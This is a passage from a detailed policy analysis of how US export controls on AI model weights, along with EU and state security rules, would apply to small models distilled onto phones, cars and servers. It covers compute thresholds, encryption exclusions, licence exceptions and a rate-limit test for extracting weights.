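Whether Apple's current models met the definition would have depended on how much computing Google used to train the Gemini teacher model and how much of Apple's training used that model's outputs. Apple could ask Google, but a company that trained a model on answers bought through an ordinary online service would have had no reliable way to find out whether it was making a controlled item.

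### Adapters and split models

An adapter is a small set of additional weights that specialises a larger model for one task while the larger model's own weights stay fixed. Developers can distribute it as a separate file. Its values are learned in training, so they are parameters. The definition's text supports treating an adapter for a covered model either as part of a model that took more than 10^26 operations to train or as a separate product of a short training run far below that threshold.

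The first reading fits the purpose of the control better if the recipient already has the main model, because the adapter, which does nothing on its own, then improves a dangerous system. The question rarely matters for phones, since a phone adapter normally works with a small model, and neither takes close to 10^26 operations to train. An adapter for a published model falls under the test for models built on open ones and would pass it easily.

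Suppose a company splits a covered model, keeping most of it on its servers and putting the first few layers, with 3 billion parameters, on each phone. The phone runs those layers and sends the intermediate result to the server. Read literally, the entry covered the layers on the phone, because it controlled parameters "for" a covered model and did not require a complete set.

The counter-argument is that these layers can't answer a question by themselves. If one assigns each parameter its share of the training operations, 3 billion parameters account for 2.7 × 10^23 operations, the same as a standalone phone model. BIS set no minimum fraction and gave no rule for dividing the operation count. The server's part was simpler, because the 2025 rule put no new restriction on using a model through an app or programming interface.

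Most current products that combine a phone with a server do not split a model in this way. Apple, for example, runs complete small models on the device and separate, larger ones on servers. In such a system, whether the weights on the device meet the definition depends on the device model's own count of training operations.

### Is training compute a good test for small models?

The best argument for the test is that a company can apply it before it has a product. Developers fix a computing budget at the start of training, and BIS noted that, for a given architecture, more computing goes with better performance. A phone maker could have shown with one multiplication that an ordinary model fell below the threshold. A test of abilities would have required evaluating the finished model, and perhaps evaluating it again after each update. *Beyond Training* (2026), a comparison of existing thresholds,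 supports this limited role: they are useful for identifying potentially powerful models, but they do not govern what happens after training.

According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the computing used to train leading models has doubled about every six months. At that rate, leading models would have passed a threshold set at twice the January 2025 level by the middle of that year, and by the end of 2026 the largest would exceed it about eightfold. Phone models would take more than four years to close the 370-fold gap, even if the computing used to train them grew as fast.

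The more serious objection for small models is that much of their ability comes from outside their own training run. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) describes distillation as the typical way to strengthen models of up to 14 billion parameters, and reports that reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error against a score, usually takes more computing and achieves less at that size. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), a large controlled study, reports that distillation beats ordinary training only up to a certain amount of computing or data, which depends on the student's size, and only if the teacher already exists or will have other uses. A company with a large closed model already has a teacher, so it can produce capable small models using an amount of computing that is a poor guide to their ability.

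BIS's note on generated data addressed this problem, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* lists distillation among the ways around other compute thresholds. But the note overcorrects by assigning all of the teacher's training compute to any student above the 10% mark, whether the student has 300 million parameters or 300 billion. Those two students would not gain the same ability, because the scaling study found that a student's performance depends on how compute is divided between teacher and student. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* also notes that existing regimes rely on developers' own figures, with no independent way to check them. A count that includes another company's unpublished training run would be even harder to verify.

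Developers can also improve a model's answers by using more computing power each time it runs, such as by letting it reason for longer. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that this could make a model trained below a threshold as capable as those above it, although many techniques stop helping after a point. It considers adding a second, lower threshold alongside 10^26. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) suggests a combined measure, a weighted sum of the logarithms of training and running compute. That would be awkward for an export control, because the exporter knows how it trained the weights but not how a recipient will run them. A phone's battery and memory limit the extra computing, but those limits no longer apply if the weights are copied to a server.

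A lower threshold would catch more small models, but experts disagree about where to set it. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements on AI, four of which give numbers. Their thresholds for requiring a licence or monitoring range from 10^22 to 10^25 training operations, and their thresholds for a ban range from 10^24 to 10^27. The 3-billion-parameter model's training compute is 27 times the lowest of these figures and 1/37 of 10^25. A control at 10^22 would therefore cover ordinary phone software, which would be difficult to license because it has millions of unknown users.

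*The Closing Window* (2026) states that any such line works only if the models developers can train below it remain safe enough to leave alone. That was a reasonable assumption in 2025 for an independently trained phone model, and the entry's line was an easy way to apply it. Whether a distilled model is safe enough depends on what it can do, which cannot be determined from the number of operations used to train it or its teacher. BIS said it would consider better measures as they became available, and it already used benchmarks to identify the best published model. Applying benchmarks to distilled models too would have separated a harmless text summariser from a small model with dangerous skills, but each new version would have needed testing before it shipped.

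## When does putting weights on a device count as an export or a transfer?

Sending a copy of the weights from the United States to another country is an export, whether the copy is stored on a phone or sent over the internet. Taking the device on to another foreign country is a reexport, and selling it second-hand within the same foreign country is an in-country transfer. Encrypting the file in transit changes little if the device can decrypt it, and giving away a closed model probably does not make it "published". A user who only sends questions to a model on a US server receives no copy, and until June 2026 BIS did not treat such use as an export.

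An export or transfer does not necessarily need a licence. As of December 2026, no control-list entry covers model weights, so most deliveries need a licence only if the destination, user or use is restricted.

### The events the regulations cover

Part 734 of the EAR, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, defines the events that can require a licence:

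- An export is the shipment or transmission of an item out of the United States in any manner, including carrying it out by hand.
- A reexport is the same kind of movement from one foreign country to another.
- A transfer (in-country) is a change of end user or end use within one foreign country.
- A release occurs when a foreign person inspects an item in a way that reveals technology or source code, or receives either in a spoken or written exchange.
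- A deemed export is the release or other transfer of technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. It counts as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency.

Technology and software fall outside the EAR if they are published, meaning made available to the public without restrictions on further dissemination. Posting a file on an open website counts as publishing it, and so does offering it through a subscription that anyone can buy.

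An export happens when the item crosses the border, even if nobody looks at it, so a phone owner who crosses a border exports the weights on the phone without ever having seen them. A release requires that somebody actually learns something. The Bureau of Industry and Security explained in the preamble to its *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016) that merely seeing a machine does not necessarily release the technology behind it, and that theoretical access to technology is not a release either.

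The exporter is the person in the United States who has the authority to decide on and control the sending of the item. That person normally is, or acts for, the party that gains most from the transaction, according to definitions quoted in a Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) advisory opinion on cloud computing.

### Are weights technology or software?

The EAR divide items into commodities (physical goods), software and technology. Software consists of programs, which are sequences of instructions for a computer. Technology is information needed to develop, produce or use an item.

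Weights don't fit neatly into either description. They are numbers, and the instructions for using them are in the model's code, so they are not obviously a program. If they are technology, they must be information needed for some other item, and the best candidate is the working model itself. BIS put ECCN 4E091 in the control list's technology group, as the letter E indicates. However, Mayer Brown points out that the 2025 rule did not settle whether a whole model is technology, and that the June 2026 letter to Anthropic did not identify the item for which the company's models were supposedly necessary. The word "models" has been in the EAR's definition of technology since at least 1996, so BIS almost certainly did not have today's AI in mind.

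Whether weights are classified as software or technology can affect whether a company needs a licence to share them. The deemed export rule covers technology and source code but not object code, the form of a program that a machine can execute. If weights are software, the file on a phone is closer to object code, and a company could show it to a foreign engineer in California without a licence, but the company might need one if weights are technology. The rules on keys and on foreign-made products also treat software and technology differently.

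### What a device inherits from the weights inside it

A product does not automatically take on the classification of everything in it. Under a long-standing BIS interpretation, a ball bearing built into a machine before shipment is no longer a bearing for licensing purposes, and the exporter classifies the machine. A part shipped separately may keep its own classification. In a BIS advisory opinion, Hess (2004) concluded that this was true of a heat exchanger that the customer would connect to a pumping system on site.

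BIS has also considered computers sold with controlled encryption software already installed. Pratt, the director of a BIS division, wrote that such a computer would generally keep its own, less strict classification if the software met the conditions of a particular licence exception. If it did not keep that classification, the combination would face stricter rules than either part alone, which he considered unreasonable.

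A weights file is more like the heat exchanger than the bearing, because the maker can replace it without changing the rest of the phone and it often arrives after the sale. The file would therefore probably keep its own classification, and a maker could need a licence for the weights even if the phone needed none. A note in the control-list entry could clarify this.

A US-made phone is subject to the EAR wherever it is. A phone made elsewhere may also be subject to the EAR if it contains controlled US parts or software, meaning those that would themselves need a licence for the phone's destination. The de minimis rule exempts the phone if this content, at its fair market price, makes up no more than 25% of the phone's value, or 10% for destinations such as Cuba, Iran and North Korea. For an $800 phone going to Germany, the limit would be $200. Few models small enough to run on a phone would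 be worth that much, although weights that a developer never sells separately are hard to price.

The exemption would nevertheless do little for controlled weights:

- If weights are software, the exemption for software supplied with a product applies only to EAR99 items and those on the control list solely for anti-terrorism reasons. ECCN 4E091 was a regional stability control, so weights under a similar entry would not qualify.
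- If weights are technology, no part of the rule fits. It compares US technology with the foreign technology mixed with it, and does not mention technology stored inside a physical product.

Either way, the weights would remain a US-origin item, which the EAR cover wherever it is. A phone made in South Korea could be outside the regulations while the American model on it was subject to them. Under today's rules, most unpublished US weights are EAR99, so they would count towards the limit only for destinations where even EAR99 items need a licence.

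### Six cases

Suppose an entry like ECCN 4E091 is in force and covers a phone's model. Strictly speaking, only someone who sends an item out of the United States is an exporter, so the last column also names people who would be responsible for a reexport or transfer.

| Case | Legal event | When it occurs | Who is likely responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone shipped with weights installed | Export, often followed by a reexport | When the weights leave the United States; again when the phone leaves the country of manufacture | Phone maker, then maker or distributor |
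| App-store download by a user abroad | Export from a US server; reexport or in-country transfer from a foreign one | When the server transmits the file | App developer, or the phone maker for its own models |
| Encrypted file with its key released on the device | Passing on the means of access, which needs the same permission as the weights | When the key reaches the device, or when the device decrypts if the key is already there | Company that supplies the key |
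| User travelling with the device | Export from the United States; reexport between foreign countries | When the traveller leaves the country | Traveller |
| Second-hand sale abroad | In-country transfer, or reexport to a buyer in another country | At handover or shipment | Seller |
| Use by a foreign national in the United States | Usually none; deemed export if the person obtains the weights as technology | When the person receives or can read them | Whoever provides them |

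Most phones are made outside the United States, so the first export can take place before the phone is built. A US company that sends its weights to a factory in India exports them at that moment. Licensing suits this kind of transaction because there is one identifiable recipient. Shipping the finished phones to Germany is a reexport. The sale in a German shop may then be a further transfer if the licence names only the distributor, but not if it already names German consumers as the end users.

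For a download, the locations of both the server and the user matter. Developers often keep copies on servers around the world to speed up delivery. Copying readable weights to a server in Ireland is an export, a download from there to France is a reexport, and a download within Ireland is an in-country transfer if it changes the end user. Merely making some encryption software available to people abroad can count as an export. The general definition has no such clause, so for weights it is the transmission that counts. Each complete download across a border counts separately, including a new copy delivered by an update, though one licence could cover many downloads.

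When an app is distributed through a store, the developer is the most likely exporter because it chooses the countries and gains most from the distribution. The store supplies the servers, as a cloud provider does, and the Bureau of Industry and Security concluded in a 2009 opinion that a cloud provider does not become the exporter when a customer exports its own data. But the opinion made an exception for a provider that acts as the agent of a foreign party, which might apply to a US store that distributes a foreign developer's app.

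Travellers would be the least likely to know that they were exporting anything. Two standing licence exceptions could help them. BAG lets people leaving the United States take personal belongings and the tools of their trade, including technology, if they do not intend to sell them. TMP lets companies and their employees take such tools abroad temporarily, normally for up to a year, if they keep control of them. Neither fits every phone owner. BAG does not obviously help a German who takes a phone from Berlin to Tokyo on holiday, because the trip does not start in the United States. BIS can also exclude sensitive items from an exception, so a new entry for weights would need to avoid excluding them by accident.

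A second-hand sale changes the end user, so the seller would be responsible for any licence, and the original exporter generally would not. In 2016 the Bureau of Industry and Security called it a basic principle that exporting an item does not cause someone else's later reexport of it. But if the seller erases the model and the buyer downloads a new copy, the maker is again the sender.

A change of end use also counts as a transfer, even if the owner sells nothing. When BIS proposed adding end use to the definition in 2015, four commenters objected that exporters could not know about or control such changes. BIS made the change in 2016 and replied that approval for one use does not cover every other use in the same country. It took the same position on data centres in November 2026. According to WilmerHale, switching advanced chips from a permitted to a prohibited use counts as a transfer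 that needs authorisation. By the same logic, a phone owner who moved a controlled model into a military drone would need permission even if the phone never left the country.

Inside the United States, a foreign student who uses a phone to summarise an email learns nothing about the weights, so there is no release. If an employer gives the same student the readable weights file to study, and weights are technology, the employer makes a deemed export. If the student extracts the file without help, the student needs the authorisation, because the rule on release also covers releasing technology to oneself. Selling the student a phone is harder to classify. The definition of a deemed export covers "releasing or otherwise transferring" technology, and BIS kept "otherwise transferring" in 2016 because a release is only one kind of transfer. On a strict reading, handing over a phone that contains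 the weights could therefore be a deemed export. This problem does not arise if weights are object code.

### Does encryption keep delivery outside the rules?

A phone maker might argue that it never exports weights, only unreadable data. Section 734.18 of the EAR gives this argument some support. Sending, taking or storing unclassified technology or software is not an export, reexport or transfer if:

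1. it is encrypted end to end, so that it stays unreadable between the originator and the intended recipient, and no third party gets the means of decrypting it;
2. the encryption meets the US federal standard FIPS 140-2 or is at least as effective;
3. nobody intentionally stores the data in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China or Russia.

During delivery, this exclusion lets a developer keep encrypted weights on a server in Ireland without exporting them, as long as it does not share the key. Data that passes through China on its way across the internet does not count as stored there.

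A phone has to decrypt encrypted weights to run the model. Under section 734.19, a company needs the same authorisation to pass on a key or password as it would for the technology or software itself, if it knows that doing so will result in an unauthorised release. The Bureau of Industry and Security explained that keys should be subject to controls much like those on the data they unlock. Without this rule, a company could email an encrypted blueprint abroad and then give the recipient the password by telephone.

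The maker cannot easily avoid the rule by installing the key first and sending the file later. Whoever uses the key causes the release and needs authorisation, even if they do not know the file is controlled. The supplier of the file is also liable if it knew a violation would follow, and a maker that designed the phone to decrypt the file would find it hard to deny knowing that the phone would do so.

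The maker's best reply is that no release takes place, because the owner has at most theoretical access to the weights if the phone decrypts them only inside protected hardware. Even if that hardware keeps the weights perfectly secret, there is still a legal question about who the intended recipient is. If it is the owner, the maker has supplied the owner with a working means of decryption. The rule also allows the originator and the recipient to be the same, so the maker could say that it is sending the file to itself. But the owner is then a third party in possession of a device that contains the key, and the exclusion may no longer apply. If it doesn't, shipping the encrypted file is an ordinary export, whether or not a release takes place. The maker's argument works only if sealing a key in a chip does not amount to providing it to the chip's owner, and the regulations do not settle that.

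The reply is weaker still if weights are software. Another paragraph of section 734.19, which BIS revised in December 2024, covers keys that allow a customer to use software or hardware. Such a key has the same classification as the product it unlocks and needs the same authorisation, even if the customer never sees the code. The paragraph also covers renewals, so if BIS imposes a licence requirement after the original export, the supplier needs a licence for later keys. A new licence requirement could therefore affect copies already abroad if the model needs a key renewal from its maker every month to keep working.

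For phones sold in China, the argument fails without any of this analysis, because the maker intends the phone to store the file there.

### Is a free closed model "published"?

Chrome's built-in model is free, and anyone with a suitable computer can get it. A company that distributes a closed model this way could argue that the weights are published and therefore outside the EAR, however much computing it used to train them.

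The best support for this view is an older encryption rule, *Publicly Available Mass Market Encryption Software* (2011). In it, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) treated posting a program for "free and anonymous download" as making it publicly available, and did not require developers of mass-market programs to publish the source code too. BIS reworded the definition of "published" in 2016 but intended to keep its scope, and said that copyright is not a relevant restriction on dissemination. A free program can therefore count as published even if its owner reserves the copyright and keeps the source code secret.

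A closed model usually comes with further restrictions. Its terms of use may forbid device owners to extract the weights or pass them on, which limits further dissemination by contract as well as copyright. Makers may enforce those terms with encryption and offer the model only on certain devices or in certain countries. The public can then use the model but is not free to share the weights.

Whether weights are technology or software also affects whether they count as published. If they are technology, an encrypted file is unlikely to qualify, because information that nobody can read has not reached the public. If they are software, the company has a better case, because they more closely resemble an ordinary free program, which people can run without seeing how it works. The company would still have to explain why its restrictions on copying do not rule out publication.

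The argument would also have undermined ECCN 4E091, which controlled closed weights but exempted published ones. A developer could have removed any model from control by giving away a sealed copy while keeping the weights secret, and BIS is unlikely to have meant that. The argument is much stronger for an unencrypted file that anyone may download anonymously and redistribute, but a model released that way is no longer closed.

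A leak would not clearly count as publication either. When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed the current definition in 2015, one commenter said it did not seem to address information posted by someone other than its rightful owner. BIS agreed in its 2016 reply and added that other laws cover such cases.

### Copies compared with remote access

When a person in Brazil uses a model on a US server, the question and answer cross the border, but the weights stay on the server. Three BIS advisory opinions support the view that this is not an export of the model, although BIS wrote them before anyone sold access to language models.

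In January 2009 the Bureau of Industry and Security answered a company's October 2008 question about renting out computing power. It said the service is outside the EAR because the provider does not ship or transmit any commodity, software or technology to the user. The provider therefore does not have to ask about the customer's nationality. But sending the customer controlled software to make the service work is an export. A provider also needs a licence if it knows that its service will directly help with certain missile projects or with chemical or biological weapons. Davis Wright Tremaine (2013) pointed out that the opinion applied only to the facts of the request, although its general message was that the cloud user is responsible for compliance.

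The 2011 opinion concerned foreign employees of cloud companies. Export Law Blog quotes its central point, that a provider is not the exporter of its customers' data and so makes no deemed export when a foreign administrator monitors the network. DeButts (2014) notes that an employee's access to controlled software or technology other than the customers' content could still require a licence.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) is the closest to the choice between keeping weights on a server and putting them on a phone. A company described an online store whose customers used applications on the provider's servers without downloading them, unlike customers of a traditional app store. The Bureau found no export of software, even if the customer used every feature, but added that there might be an export of technology. An AI model's answer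 could raise that issue if it contained controlled information, such as instructions for making a listed machine, but the export would then be the answer and not the weights.

The Bureau of Industry and Security still listed all three opinions under *Advisory Opinions* on its website at the end of May 2026. Two weeks later, the letter to Anthropic treated remote access to a model as a release. Commerce kept to this view when it partially relaxed the restrictions on 26 June, referring to "deemed exports and reexports" (quoted in Reddie 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). Reddie argues that in such cases access to a capability crosses the border, not possession of the technology.

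The letter's position is hard to reconcile with the EAR's definition of a release, because an ordinary answer from a model does not reveal the model's weights. No court ruled on it, and Mayer Brown reported on 30 June that the three opinions were still on the BIS website. The opinions remain the better guide to the published rules, although Commerce has departed from them once.

The November 2026 rule on remote access to chips restricts the use of exported hardware to serve certain customers, but it does not resolve the question for models. WilmerHale describes the restriction as a significant exception to the earlier guidance on cloud computing. The Remote Access Security Act, which would settle BIS's power over remote access, had not become law by 18 November, and it will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

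This uncertainty does not affect an on-device copy, because a file leaves the country. Under the published rules, a company that puts a small model on the phone and keeps a larger one's weights on a server in the United States exports the small model to each user abroad, but not the larger one. A developer that wanted to avoid a control on weights would therefore have good reason to keep its strongest models off users' devices.

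## What must a holder of controlled weights do to protect them, and could a device owner do it?

Under the 2025 rule, a company that wanted to receive controlled weights abroad without an individual licence had to keep them in a guarded, annually audited facility with vetted staff. A bank with a locked server could have met those conditions at considerable expense, but no phone owner or driver could have. BIS never enforced the conditions, and it withdrew them in November 2026. The duties in force today come from the European Union and California, and they apply to the largest models, not to a small model on a consumer device.

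### The only licence exception for controlled weights

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wanted the most advanced models to leave the United States only for secure premises. In the preamble to the 2025 rule, BIS noted that a thief who has a model's weights can more easily remove the developer's safeguards, and that it would be hard to stop copies from spreading after a single theft. It therefore called the potential risk from even one diversion extreme.

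The rule offered one standing permission for weights, License Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA). The text in eCFR's *License Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA)*, which was still on the books in August 2026, set three conditions:

1. The recipient or its ultimate parent company has its headquarters in one of 19 listed places: the United States, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia, New Zealand and 12 European countries.
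2. The recipient is not located in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China or Russia.
3. The recipient will store the weights in a "facility" that complies with paragraphs 14, 15 and 18 of BIS's security guidelines.

These terms would have allowed a German bank to receive weights at its Singapore branch. Swiss and Polish banks could not have used the exception even at their head offices, because neither country was on the list.

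Private buyers do not fit the first condition, since a person has no headquarters. A phone maker might have tried to get around this by keeping ownership of the weights and only licensing their use. The rule defined the final recipient as the entity that owns the item, so a US maker could have claimed to be exporting to itself. The maker would still have needed a facility. The exception did not define "facility", but paragraph 14 is about data centres, which the rule describes as housing a "multi-racked, networked computer system", and a phone hardly fits that description.

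Exporters also had to ensure that the recipient had the security measures in place. BIS required a signed certificate from recipients of chips but set no such form for weights, so exporters would have had to decide what evidence was enough. An exporter could feasibly check the measures at one bank, but not those of a million phone buyers.

BIS originally wrote the guidelines for validated end users, the data-centre operators it had approved to receive advanced chips. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an archived copy of the rule, contains all 19 paragraphs. Paragraph 8, which applied only to these operators, let them store controlled weights at, or send them to, only facilities in the 19 listed places or facilities elsewhere that companies from those places owned or operated. None of these facilities could be in Macau or an embargoed country. A validated operator that also made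 phones could not have put controlled weights on its customers' phones, but it could have published them worldwide, because the guidelines exempted intentional publication.

A company that could not use AIA could still apply for an individual licence, and the preamble says BIS would normally approve applications for the 19 places. BIS could therefore conceivably have granted a licence for phones in Germany, on whatever security terms it chose, but nobody tested this. Holders had until 15 January 2026 to comply with the three security paragraphs, but BIS announced eight months before that date that it would not enforce the rule. Holland & Knight confirms that the November 2026 rule removed AIA and the authorisation for validated data centres.

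### The conditions applied to a phone, a car and a locked server

A typical phone model fell far below the compute threshold, so suppose a maker has distilled one from a closed frontier model and the result counts as controlled. The maker wants to install it in phones and cars, and to supply a larger controlled model on a locked server at a German bank.

| Condition (paragraph) | Phone | Car | Server at the bank |
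|---|---|---|---|
| FedRAMP High controls, confirmed yearly by an outside assessor (14) | No | No | Possible, but expensive |
| Windowless server area, with guards or a monitored perimeter (14) | No | No | Yes in a data centre, unlikely in a branch office |
| Mechanisms to detect and defeat tampering (14) | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Records of how people use the model (15) | Possible, at a cost to privacy | Possible, at a cost to privacy | Yes |
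| Storage on a device that no other organisation uses (15) | No | Only with a separate computer for the model | Yes |
| Limits on the output rate of every interface (15) | For apps, but not for the storage | For apps, but not for the storage | Yes, if the bank's staff cannot reach the weights file |
| Vetted staff and an insider-threat programme (18) | No | No | Yes |

Paragraph 14 covers the building and its controls. FedRAMP is the US government's programme for certifying cloud services that its agencies use. Its "High" tier is for the most sensitive unclassified data and has roughly 400 controls from a catalogue by the National Institute of Standards and Technology. BIS named nine further controls from the same catalogue, including break-in tests of the building, a security operations centre and restrictions on who can install software. The assessor who confirmed compliance each year had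 to have certified a FedRAMP High cloud provider before.

Phones already have some of the technical features in the catalogue, such as encrypted storage and software that won't start if someone has altered it. But many of the controls are meant for organisations and require an incident team, training and written plans, which a household doesn't have. The restriction on installing software also conflicts with the purpose of a phone, since owners expect to add whatever apps they want.

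The physical conditions are harder for a device owner to meet. The server area could not have windows, and the site needed either round-the-clock guard patrols or an intrusion alarm with a response within 15 minutes. A car has an alarm, but nobody has to respond to it, and the driver may leave the car on a public street all night. A bank's main data centre probably meets most of these conditions already. The bank's main obstacle would be the audit, since a German bank that sells no cloud services to US agencies has no other reason to seek FedRAMP certification.

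Paragraph 15, on computers and their connections, required weights to be on dedicated devices that no other organisation used and that held no other organisation's data. An ordinary phone holds data from dozens of app companies and often from the owner's employer. A car maker could come closer by giving the model its own computer, separate from the one that runs navigation and music apps. The condition is also awkward for the locked server if the developer remains the holder and only places the machine in the bank's building, because the bank is then another organisation. If the bank is the holder, its own data can be on the machine.

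The holder also had to follow the National Security Agency's advice on deploying AI systems and log how people used the model, including any fine-tuning. A phone could store this log locally, but the log would help detect theft or misuse only if the phone sent it to the maker, which would reduce the owner's privacy.

Paragraph 18 required the holder to plan how it would vet everyone with access to the data centre or its systems. The holder had to check anyone with unescorted access against US sanctions lists. It also had to exclude people who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of Macau or an embargoed country, and look more closely at those who had worked for companies based there. Under the same rules for phones, a shop would have had to ask about the work history of each customer and of everyone they lend the phone to. Repair shops and second-hand buyers would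 raise the same problem.

A separate provision let permanent regular employees of companies from the 19 places receive the weights without a deemed-export licence, whatever their nationality. It covered only employees, so it would not have helped a phone maker give the weights to its customers.

The device maker could meet much of paragraph 15, because it designs the storage, the software interfaces and the logging. But it cannot supply guarded premises or vetted staff for the owner, so better engineering would never have brought a consumer device within the exception. To allow such devices, a future rule would have to drop the conditions on premises and people and rely on the hardware alone.

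### The six-month test

Paragraph 15 contained one condition that lends itself to arithmetic. It dealt with an intruder who is already inside the system and needs to get a very large file out through a narrow connection. The holder had to take three steps for every interface that gave direct or indirect access to the weights:

1. Work out how much data per second the interface needs to send for its legitimate purpose.
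2. Monitor the flow and cap it at that rate.
3. Check whether someone could extract the weights within six months at the capped rate. If so, allow access only through a narrow, well-defined programming interface, such as one for asking the model questions, and secure it against extraction.

Six months is about 15.8 million seconds, so the rate at which the third step takes effect is:

critical rate = size of the weights ÷ 15.8 million seconds

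The table compares this rate with ordinary text output, at about 4 bytes per token, and with copying the file from local storage at a modest 100 MB per second.

| Size of the weights | Critical rate | Equivalent in text | Time to copy from local storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 TB | 63 kB per second | 16,000 tokens per second | 2.8 hours |
| 500 GB (1 trillion parameters at 4 bits) | 32 kB per second | 7,900 tokens per second | 83 minutes |
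| 4 GB (Chrome's built-in models) | 250 bytes per second | 63 tokens per second | 40 seconds |
| 1.5 GB (3 billion parameters at 4 bits) | 95 bytes per second | 24 tokens per second | 15 seconds |

The test makes sense for a large model in a data centre. An administrator's connection to the server rarely needs to send 63 kB every second for months, so the holder can cap it below that rate, and an intruder would then need more than half a year to extract the file. A busy chat service would exceed the rate, since sending 50 tokens per second to each of about 300 people takes roughly 16,000 tokens per second. A service that exceeds the rate is still allowed, but it must use a narrow interface, as chat services normally do.

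For a small model, even normal conversation exceeds the rate. A 1.5 GB model that writes 24 tokens per second produces as many bytes in six months as its weights file contains. This calculation assumes the worst case, in which every outgoing byte carries a byte of the weights. That would require an intruder who has taken over the output, so the calculation doesn't show that anyone could reconstruct the weights from the model's answers. But a limit on bytes loses its value as models shrink, because any interface slow enough to meet it would be too slow to be useful.

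Copying the 1.5 GB file from local storage takes 15 seconds, which is about a million times faster than the critical rate of 95 bytes per second would allow. The maker cannot solve this by slowing the storage to that rate, because the phone would then need six months to load its own model. Once the model is in working memory, the processor reads it even faster. If the model uses all 1.5 GB for each token and generates 20 tokens per second, the processor must read 30 GB per second.

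The maker would therefore have to rely on the other option, a narrow programming interface. This is realistic for apps, which can send the model a prompt and get an answer back without opening the file. But the rule applied to every interface, which would include the file system, the storage chip and any repair port. A sealed module that decrypts the weights internally and outputs only answers would come much closer to meeting the rule, provided that the owner could not extract the weights by taking it apart.

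The test also applied to each interface separately, so two interfaces just under the limit would together let someone extract the weights in three months. This loophole would be much larger on consumer devices, because every phone of the same model holds the same file. A thief who controlled 1,000 phones and took a different thousandth of the file from each could assemble the whole file in under four and a half hours, even if every phone kept to 95 bytes per second. A rate limit that protects a file stored in a few places therefore does little for one stored in millions.

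### What the EU's Code of Practice requires

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, to protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out one way to comply. A provider can choose another, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains, but the duty is binding, and the Commission has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026.

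The Code starts from a "Security Goal", in which the provider names the attackers it intends to withstand. The appropriate measures depend on that goal, according to ALLAI (2025), a Dutch organisation concerned with responsible AI, and include protection against insiders as well as outside intruders. For unreleased weights, ASIS International, an association of security professionals, lists several specific measures:

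- a secure internal register of all devices and locations where the provider stores the weights;
- safeguards against unauthorised copying to devices the provider does not manage;
- protection against unauthorised access while the weights are in transit, in storage or in temporary storage;
- physical access to data centres only for people who need it, with regular inspections for intruders and unknown devices.

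These duties overlap considerably with the 2025 US guidelines. However, BIS prescribed details down to the guards' response time, whereas the Code lets the provider choose measures that suit its goal.

Published models are largely outside these duties. The provider's security commitment for a model ends when it makes the weights publicly available for download or securely deletes them. A closed model is also exempt if anyone can download a more capable one. BIS had a similar exclusion, but it compared amounts of training. The Code compares capabilities, which suits small models better because a phone model distilled from a powerful teacher is exempt if a better model is available for download.

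Few phone models need that exemption. The European Commission describes the security chapter as relevant only to the small number of providers of the most advanced models. The AI Act presumes systemic risk above 10^25 training operations, far more than an ordinary phone model takes. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold, but it is unlikely to designate an ordinary text summariser. The large model used to train a phone model is much more likely to be covered. If it is, its provider must protect the large model's weights in the data centre, but the Code doesn't require it to protect the smaller model's weights on the phone.

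If a provider did ship a covered closed model on phones, the measures would be poorly suited to them. A register of "all devices" would have to list every customer's phone and keep up with resales. The provider could argue that the safeguard against unauthorised copies did not apply because it had authorised the copying, or that a model in customers' hands is no longer unreleased. The second argument is weak because the commitment continues until the public can download the weights, and a sealed copy inside a phone does not obviously meet that condition. On the stricter reading, the provider would remain responsible for weights in places it cannot inspect or lock.

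### State laws on stolen weights

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since January 2026. It applies to general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations, which it calls frontier models, and puts its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Two of its provisions concern the security of weights.

Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorised modification or transfer. The law sets no minimum level of security, so a developer with modest precautions complies if it describes them truthfully and keeps to them. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, has drafted a template framework that marks which passages come from the EU Code and which from SB 53. A developer can evidently cover both with much the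 same document.

The other provision requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. Theft of a frontier model's weights counts as such an incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, so this provision might not require a developer to report that a foreign intelligence service had stolen its best model.

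California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10^26, the same figure BIS used, so an ordinary phone model is far below it too. SB 53 counts the model's original training and later modifications but, unlike BIS's rule, does not add a teacher model's training to the student's total. Even for a frontier model, the developer must describe security measures only for unreleased weights, and it is doubtful whether these include a file the developer has deliberately installed on customers' devices.

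New York's RAISE Act imposes no duties until it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will then require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 was stricter about theft. It would have required developers to report stolen weights if the theft showed an increased risk of critical harm, even if no one was injured. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it closer to California's law.

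The June 2025 bill went further on small models by also covering those distilled from a frontier model if their training computing cost more than $5 million. It would still not have covered an ordinary phone model. Training the 3-billion-parameter model costs about half a million dollars, assuming a rented chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second and costs $2.50 an hour.

### RAND's security levels as a voluntary yardstick

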